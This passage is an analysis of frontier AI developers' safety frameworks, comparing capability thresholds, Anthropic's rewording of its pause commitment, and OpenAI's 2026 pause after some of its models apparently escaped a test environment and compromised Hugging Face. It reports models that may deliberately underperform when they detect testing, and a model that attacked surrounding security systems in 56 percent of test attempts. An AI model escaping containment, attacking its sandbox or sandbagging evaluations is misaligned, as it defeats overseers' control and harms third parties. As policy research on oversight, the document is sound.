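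Anterola and colleagues give an example from April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as having reached its lower threshold and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts but triggered nothing in Anthropic's framework, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic does put strong cybersecurity safeguards on the public version of its top model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but its framework doesn't specify the level of capability at which outsiders should expect them.

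Anterola and colleagues suggest a common minimum standard for cyber risk, under which a single complete run of the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget should trigger stronger safeguards. An auditor could check this fairly easily, but the harm estimates behind it are much less certain. They start from a global cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own guesses.

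For AI research, they found enough common ground to propose a common minimum, which is AI progress at five times its normal rate for at least three months. That would produce fifteen months of progress in three, a gain of twelve months. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, also gains twelve months over a year. The common minimum is less strict because a model would need to be more capable to produce that gain in three months.

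They could not set a minimum for biology because no existing test does everything that an auditor would need. The companies' wording is similar at the lower level. But models already score close to the maximum on written questions about planning an attack, so the questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Nobody has a good test for the later stages, such as spreading an agent. Anthropic's trials, in which people work with and without a model's help, come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them.

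Outside testing hasn't filled this gap. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) spent ten working days testing whether the model would speed up AI research. METR said this work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### One biology threshold in two wordings

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biology thresholds are among the most similar in the industry. The table compares the wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, with the wording in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the version Anterola and colleagues used in their comparison that month.

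| | Anthropic | OpenAI | What assessors could disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Whether doubling a small chance of success is enough |
| Help for whom | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background | Whether a physics graduate counts |
| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | Whether the comparison group may use today's internet |
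| To do what | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a threat | Whether producing an agent is enough without spreading it |
| How dangerous | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | A known biological or chemical threat | Whether a poison that could kill a dozen people counts |

In a hypothetical trial, 200 biology graduates attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles producing a pathogen. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Six people succeed in the first group and twelve in the second.

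A first assessor concludes that the model has reached both thresholds, because it doubled the chance of success and many people have biology degrees. A second assessor objects that 88 of the 100 people with the model still failed, and that a difference of six between groups of this size could easily be luck. The second assessor adds that nobody in the trial had to spread anything, so the trial can't show that the model would help someone *deploy* a weapon, as Anthropic's wording requires. The first assessor replies that the lack of evidence about deployment doesn't matter for OpenAI's threshold, and that the trial probably understates the model's effect, since the comparison group had much better tools than anyone had in 2021.

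Both assessors have read the text and the data correctly. Karnofsky's suggested threshold, a better than 10 percent chance of success, would settle part of their disagreement, since 12 percent is above it. They would still have to agree on whether the laboratory task was about as hard as making the real thing.

Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided this argument by acting before they were sure. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached the lower threshold. Later that year OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model qualified. Google DeepMind, whose threshold is broadly similar, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The wording alone doesn't show whether the model was less helpful with biology or Google wanted stronger proof.

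### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

Anthropic still treats its new models, including Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). The higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, has caused more problems.

Until May 2026, a model reached Anthropic's higher threshold if it could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic admitted in April that, taken "at face value", this wording described help that many models already gave. It called this a very literal reading that missed the risk it cared about, and said it would probably change the wording.

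It did so on 26 May. The new wording requires more help from the model, which must be able to replace a world-leading specialist (there may be only hundreds) throughout the process, from designing an agent to spreading it. But the weapon can now be less damaging, as it only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic judged that its next top model, Mythos 5, had not reached the higher threshold. But it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding comes close to meeting the old wording, at least on the amount of help. Anthropic has a fair defence of the change, because a threshold that many existing models have passed can't pick out the dangerous ones. However, the company raised the threshold when a plain reading of the old wording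 had put its own models over it, and it did not need approval from anyone outside.

The later judgments are similar. Anthropic held "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short. MCNAIR, an outside group, found in a review that this decision depended mostly on exercises in which the model, working with people, failed to show good strategic judgment or come up with expert-level ideas. Three weeks later, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model.

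In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the results. In one exercise, sixteen participants had sixteen hours to work with the model on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

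The graders' estimate of the value of the model's help had nearly doubled in under two months, while Anthropic's conclusion stayed the same. These can both be right, since a model can save people a great deal of work without replacing a rare expert. Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises AI companies, agreed with the decision. But he wanted to know what higher number would have changed it, and doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in advance.

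The decision may also have mattered less than it seems. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded biology safeguards even though it had judged the model to be below the higher threshold. For models above that threshold, Anthropic's policy mainly commits the company to applying existing protections to a wider range of uses.

### The case for leaving the standard open

Developers have a serious argument for not fixing a pass mark. Anthropic states that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. If a company had chosen written questions about planning a biological attack as its deciding test in 2024, leading models would have been judged dangerous by it within about a year, whether or not they could help anyone make a weapon. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may deliberately underperform, so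 models with the same score can have different abilities.

Flexibility has sometimes led to more caution, too. Anthropic and OpenAI acted on the lower biology threshold without first requiring proof, which they might still not have.

Anthropic also acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are good enough. This is close to Franck's point that a flexible rule needs a trusted interpreter. Immature measurement is a good reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but a much weaker reason to let the developer be the only judge, or to let it skip writing down before each round of tests which results would change its mind.

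For at least one of its biology trials, Anthropic decided in advance to treat a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. According to Anterola and colleagues, scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, and the next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. With such small samples, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. But setting a numerical threshold let outsiders see how close the company thought it was to the warning sign, which they couldn't learn from a phrase like "significantly help".

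The frameworks therefore mostly agree on which dangers to test for and, more loosely, on when to test, but they leave open how rigorous the tests must be and how to judge the results. If a leading developer released a new model without testing whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, other people could recognise the breach at once. The breach would be much harder to establish if the developer ran weak tests, or ran strong ones and resolved any doubts about the results in its own favour. These judgements also affect pausing, because a developer that judges its model to be below the threshold never has to consider whether its pause clause applies.

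## The written commitment to pause when safeguards are inadequate

Anthropic's framework was the first to include a promise to pause, and the company has reworded that promise several times since 2023. The versions differ in what would require the company to stop and in who has to prove what before it may continue.

### From "pause the scaling" to "not to train or deploy"

Anthropic's September 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with more dangerous models at higher levels that required stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of models, delay the deployment of new ones, or both. Scaling means training larger and more capable models. The commitment applied whenever the company could scale faster than it could follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic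 called this commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its policy.

The words "and/or" left room for a company to delay only deployment and continue training. But the policy also covered dangers that arise before release. A thief might steal a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, or a model might escape while the company was using it internally. Delaying release would not address either danger, so for these dangers the natural reading is a pause in training.

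Such a pause could have been long and very expensive. Anthropic set no limit on how long it might last, and warned that complying with the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, because affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

In the second version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models "unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This wording is about as demanding as the first version's and arguably clearer, because it names both training and deployment. The bigger changes were to what counted as adequate. Anthropic replaced lists of specific security measures with descriptions of the result they should achieve, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to show that a model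 was far enough below the thresholds.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out a fairly full procedure for the commitment. Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. If the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic made a softer promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Under this version, the developer of Heron, the invented model whose weights criminals could steal, could not have released it without fixing its security or finding a stopgap that made the risk acceptable.

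A company can make a pause clause easier to satisfy without changing the clause. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for models like Heron so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee stealing the weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could manage such a theft, and that people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied the standard to a model. The reasoning may well be right, but the change also left the company with less to do before it could release that model.

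### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards with a table that has two columns of safeguards for each threshold. One column lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement whatever its competitors do. The other lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry would have to implement to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and the company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

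For the lower biology threshold, the two columns are similar. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and expects this to satisfy the industry standard too. A developer in Heron's position would therefore break its plan if it released the model with weaker security than it already gave to similar models, but the policy does not explicitly require it to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead. The company publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.

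The standard for that decision has also changed. Earlier versions required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models below an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, Anthropic explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it may point out that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis.

If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on a marginal analysis to justify continuing, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks. If the analysis plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must both approve the report. The value of that approval depends on the trust's independence. One participant in a discussion of the 2023 post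 *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to careless ones, and it added that such a company would lose its chance to do safety research. The argument is strongest when a careless rival is close behind and a pause would be long. It is weaker when the careful company's own progress is what pushes its rivals to hurry. It also depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier making the outcome safer, which some of the company's critics don't accept. Anthropic gave up the commitment in anticipation of a pause that would do more harm than good, and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

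The company took on two new duties in exchange. It must publish the Risk Reports, and under some conditions show a nearly unredacted one to outside reviewers, who are free to publish their disagreements. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. It promises to report openly on its progress towards these goals, but not to reach them. The new duties are far less burdensome than an open-ended pause, but they are fairly specific, and outsiders could recognise many of the possible breaches.

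### When Anthropic must still delay

The only explicit duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and they are the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4. Both duties apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines by a single threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon does not trigger either duty, however poor its safeguards are.

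| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Yes, until it matches those competitors' overall level of protection |
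| At least one such competitor cannot make a strong argument for safety | No |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it |

The first duty can delay Anthropic by no more than its lead over its nearest competitor. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs a year to secure a new model, it must wait until the competitor has nearly caught up, and may then proceed with at least eight months of security work unfinished. The 2023 wording would have required it to wait the whole year.

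The second duty resembles a promise to cooperate as long as everyone else does. In Ostrom's game, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, such promises can support cooperation if the players can see each other's moves. But the duty binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. A single careless or secretive developer therefore releases Anthropic from the duty, and would also release any other company that had adopted the same appendix.

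The appendix also requires less caution when Anthropic is uncertain. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it. The appendix requires a delay only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment.

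Five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix saying that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic explained that readers had asked for clearer language, and that the company had always been free to pause. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, the sentence is a "may" rather than a "must", and any company may already stop selling its product. The sentence makes it easier for critics to ask whether Anthropic considered a pause, but Anthropic can decide against one without breaching it.

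### The AI research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on which both duties depend.

Anthropic first adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The upper one was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling combines growth in computing power with more efficient use of it. A model at the upper threshold needed at least enough security to stop a state from stealing its weights. Anthropic also expected to have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals.

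On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Crossing the lower threshold would probably not have forced a pause, although the timing looks suspicious. That threshold required a security standard that Anthropic already applied to its top models, plus a written argument much like the sabotage reports it had begun to publish. Crossing the upper threshold could have stopped Anthropic's work.

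Version 3.0 replaced both with one threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since. Under version 3.4, the company meets the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling of the usual rate of improvement in AI capabilities, as long as automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress.

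In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two ordinary years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress would mean achieving that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily do this, since twice the effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

In July Anthropic also clarified that doubling the rate of progress does not meet the threshold if AI tools are only offsetting a slowdown. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without the tools, and they keep it steady, the rate is double what it would otherwise have been. The company says it wants to detect when AI starts to dramatically speed up its own improvement, and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

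By the summer, the evidence put the acceleration close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had read the unredacted report, used its private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times in a year, against the 81 needed to reach the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

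Anthropic announced its decision on 10 November in a filing to securities regulators. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But in the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The company also redacted its forecasts from METR's published assessment, so outsiders can't check the basis for the decision.

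Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold called for the measures in Anthropic's own column, but did not oblige the company to stop training, using or releasing any model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes the progress of most of these measures as of 19 October, three weeks before the announcement.

| Measure planned for the threshold | Progress |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research projects on security | "Broadly achieved": prototypes of highly secure systems, though without matching physical security |
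| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | Due by 1 January 2027 |
| Internal attacks on safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do | Complete: an automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
| Systematic assessments of the models' alignment | In use, but Anthropic retired the related goal in its existing form |
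| Risk Reports that at least one outside party reviews | METR reviewed the section on AI research in the August report |

The roadmap sets out a fair amount of work, and Anthropic finished one item more than two months early. It had also moved the deadline for the first security project from May to September. Anthropic anticipated in the roadmap that AI could automate or dramatically speed up research "as soon as early 2027", and most of the goals were due by then.

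The industry column is much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It should be able to argue the same about its own insiders, including the chief executive. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic aims to broadly harden its security by July 2027, which suggests that it could not yet make the first argument.

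It is harder to say whether the appendix applied, because Anthropic's announcement was about its rate of progress, while the duties to delay are about models. If no current model was "highly capable", the first duty could apply only if Anthropic would "imminently develop" one, and the filing gave no date. Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor was about to do the same, which would have been hard to find with OpenAI and Google DeepMind close behind.

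The same development would have been much more awkward under version 2.2, which barred Anthropic from training or deploying a model at the upper threshold without security against theft by states. The comparison isn't exact, because that threshold depended on what a model could do, not on what Anthropic expected of later models. The clause would probably have applied to the next model rather than halting work on the day of the announcement. Anthropic would then have had to secure its models, stop, or openly change the rule, which it could have done in advance.

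Dropping the pause may have made it easier for Anthropic to announce the crossing early, though the announcement then had lighter consequences. If admitting that a threshold has been met would halt a company's research, its managers have a strong reason to wait for proof. For this kind of threshold, proof comes late, because an acceleration in research can be measured only after the research has happened. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, but the company's own column did not require that.

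### How other developers word the promise

METR's comparison shows which frameworks have conditions for halting, but not how firm those conditions are. The next table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with the OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks in force in December 2025, when METR made its comparison. Companies revise these documents often, so some of the wording may have changed since then.

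| Developer | Verb | Stage | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "Will" delay in two situations; otherwise "would strongly consider" pausing | Development and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The duty to delay usually doesn't arise |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "Must" have sufficient safeguards | Release at the lower threshold, and also development at the upper one | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | It may lower its safeguards if it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival |
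| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Releases "only after" approval, but "recommends" security levels | General release, and large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | An internal governance body | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta (February 2025) | Stop development, or do not release | Development at the highest risk level, release at the next | Senior leadership | No separate exception, but the highest level covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe |
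| xAI (August 2025) | "May" shut a system down | Release and operation | Not clearly specified | No separate exception |

Suppose a rival releases a model as dangerous as Heron with its weights poorly protected. OpenAI could relax its own safeguards, but it would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change and remain more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind could decide that its measures were no longer worth adopting alone. Meta could argue that its own equally dangerous model no longer made anything possible that the rival's model did not. xAI would hardly need an exception, because it says only that it "may" shut down a system.

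OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix both make the company's duty depend on its competitors. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards unless a rival has already gone ahead without them, whereas Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are behind or safe. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which is probably the usual case, OpenAI must still have adequate safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't have to delay.

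Of the five companies' frameworks, OpenAI's was the closest to the pause requirement, at least at the upper threshold, where it covers development as well as release. Its weak point is the word "sufficient", because OpenAI's own leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough. None of the five companies gives that decision to an outsider. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot contain its risks would bind all five in the same words, but each signatory would still make that judgment itself.

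The exceptions also differ in how much a company must disclose when it uses them. A company that uses OpenAI's exception must admit publicly that it has lowered its standards because of a rival, which would embarrass it and warn everyone else. A developer whose threshold refers to what is already available can reach the same result through a technical assessment, and outsiders might never learn that competition was a factor. Stelling and colleagues' worry about companies that measure risk relative to their competitors applies mostly to this second kind of wording.

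### Was the pause ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". In his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

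Some people had got that impression from the company's own staff. One commenter on his post wrote that employees had contrasted the policy with the company's vaguer assurances, calling it an "explicit commitment" that the commenter should hold the company to. Another said that Karnofsky was an exception and had been clear and consistent over the years.

The disagreement is partly about the word "binding", which can mean that a promise creates a duty or that the person who made it can't take it back. Anthropic's promise was binding in the first sense. The company wrote "We commit to pause", and it would have broken that promise if it had kept scaling without the required safeguards while those words were in force. The promise was never binding in the second sense, because Anthropic kept the power to amend its policy, but it still created a duty until it was amended, just as a law is binding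 until a parliament repeals it.

Anthropic did not break its policy, and Karnofsky's argument therefore answers the charge that it did. The argument is less effective against the complaint that Anthropic encouraged people to rely on the policy. A promise of this kind is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, and people who joined the company or defended it may have counted on Anthropic to keep it then. If staff presented a revisable policy as fixed, they misled those people, even if the text was accurate all along.

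The earlier language about competitors also makes the rewrite harder to explain. If Anthropic could already relax its commitments when rivals ignored theirs, it had a way out of the problem it described. But the old policy would have required it to announce at the critical moment that it was setting aside a commitment, whereas under the new one it continues by default and needs a special reason to stop. Karnofsky's side can reply that announcing the change early, while no pause was due, was more honest than waiting for the emergency.

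Mowshowitz also complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new text has "no pre-deployment gate", meaning no condition that a model must meet before release. He worried too that Anthropic would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, and might then never seriously consider pausing. His complaint about the gate is mostly right. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant releases, and Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but neither step has a stated standard that a model could fail. His worry about pausing is a prediction, and the pause of November 2026 counts against it, at least for releases.

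Williams and Freund called version 3.0 the policy's "most significant update yet". They summarised the old policy as a set of capability levels, the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each one, and a commitment to pause. News coverage also treated the pause as the main loss. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The policy actually required acceptable risk rather than certainty and allowed interim measures, so at least some outsiders thought Anthropic had promised more than it had.

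Version 3.0 added to what Anthropic must publish, and these observers still objected, which is good evidence that they thought the policy included a duty to stop. Anthropic's behaviour also supports this. Karnofsky predicted the complaints, and within weeks the company had added its sentence about considering a pause.

But the critics here were commentators, policy researchers and people in an online community that cares a great deal about AI risk. They were not Anthropic's competitors, whose disapproval would be better evidence of a norm among developers. Semafor's reporting on one competitor suggests sympathy instead. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though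 he wanted the industry to slow down. If other developers thought Anthropic had abandoned a shared duty, they had an obvious opportunity to say so and an easy way to win over its disappointed supporters.

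## Pausing in practice and in the pledges of 2026

A company can promise to pause years before it has to do so. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. Over the next few months, the heads of leading developers called for slower progress, and their companies signed several pledges. These events are the best test so far of whether developers accept a duty to pause, but to interpret them we need to know what would count as acceptance.

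### How to tell whether a norm holds up

A norm is robust if people still accept it and act on it when others challenge it or when they have a lot to lose by following it. Robustness matters more for pausing than for publishing, because the duty to pause usually applies just when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing.

Arguing about a norm doesn't necessarily weaken it. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that the effect depends on whether people dispute the norm's validity (whether it is right at all) or its application (whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there). A driver who tells a police officer that the limit on this road is 60, not 50, still accepts speed limits, unlike one who says the state has no business limiting speed. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect norms to weaken when many people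 dispute their validity, but to survive disputes about application, which can even make them clearer.

A developer that says "our safeguards are good enough, so we can carry on" is disputing how the pause requirement applies. One that says "no company should have to stop while its rivals continue" is disputing its validity, at least as a duty for companies acting alone. But disputes about application are less harmless when each developer judges its own case, because a developer can then avoid pausing without challenging the requirement itself.

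Anette Stimmer's *Beyond Internalization* (2019) separates the reason behind a norm from the act it calls for. People can agree on the reason and still disagree about the act, an outcome she calls "norm recognition". For example, two AI developers may agree that safety has to keep up with capability, but one stops training while the other hires an auditor.

Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, recommend looking at what people believe, say and do, across as many kinds of actor as possible. They studied the norm against impunity for international crimes among ordinary citizens and rebel groups as well as governments. They found that its core was robust, but that people still disputed where and through which institutions it should apply. They also warn against relying on documents, since governments can pass the same resolution for very different reasons.

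Simmons and Jo compare a norm's supporters to an investment portfolio. If states support a norm only while it isn't too burdensome, and they all have similar interests, a single shock can make nearly all of them abandon it at once. Supporters with different interests are less likely to abandon it together.

By this measure, a norm of pausing among frontier developers would be fragile even if all of them believed in it. They compete for the same customers and investors, so a rival's sudden lead would tempt all of them to keep training. Support from governments, insurers or the companies' own staff would make the norm less fragile, because a rival's lead affects them differently. Simmons and Jo accept that the right mix of supporters varies with the norm, and here the developers matter most because only they can stop the training.

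### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

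OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is a large part of how developers make models better at acting on their own. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring.

On 7 August OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached its Critical cyber threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models one level lower, at High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI continued the work on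 Astra that already met the stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, much of the other work on Astra was still on hold, as was the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned. The company wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

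OpenAI's new monitoring system includes a small if-then commitment. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. No company's clause for pausing a whole model specifies nearly as exactly who must act, when and how.

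OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while Sol did so in 56 percent of attempts when its production safeguards were off.

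These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided that the results were good enough. It did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. It was also relying on other safeguards, including classifiers and monitors that can stop the model while it is working. OpenAI released the model that autumn as GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

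### Did the framework require it?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He thus presents the pause as compliance with a rule. Axios had also reported in August that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development.

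OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* supports this for some of the work that OpenAI stopped, because at the Critical level it requires adequate safeguards during development as well as for release, "irrespective of deployment plans". The requirement covers the rest of that work less well.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | How long | Reason it gave | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Briefly for some work, longer for the rest | The Hugging Face incident | Probably not, since OpenAI had not yet found that a model might be Critical |
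| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The August post cites both the incident and Astra, while the September post mentions only the incident | Unclear, and probably not for models below Critical |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security standards | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Yes, if "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold |
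| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The need for stronger security and more evidence of good behaviour | Probably, if the run would have produced a Critical model |

The two-week pause in training, the best-known part of the episode, is therefore the hardest part to credit to the framework. Some of that training involved Astra, but OpenAI did not publish the pause's start and end dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pause came before the warning about Astra. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop and repair its systems, which had just been the source of a break-in. It faced a lawsuit over the incident, and customers might reasonably have wondered about its security.

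Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the incident, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If that is right, the company's caution in August was due in good part to the incident.

The slowdown on Astra is better evidence that the framework guided OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof, although the model had caused no accident. It also did not invoke the exception that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival has gone ahead without them. The framework's influence is still hard to separate from that of the incident, because OpenAI was already rebuilding its security when it tested Astra. California law had also required the company to follow its framework since January, though the possible fine was tiny compared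 with the cost of the delay.

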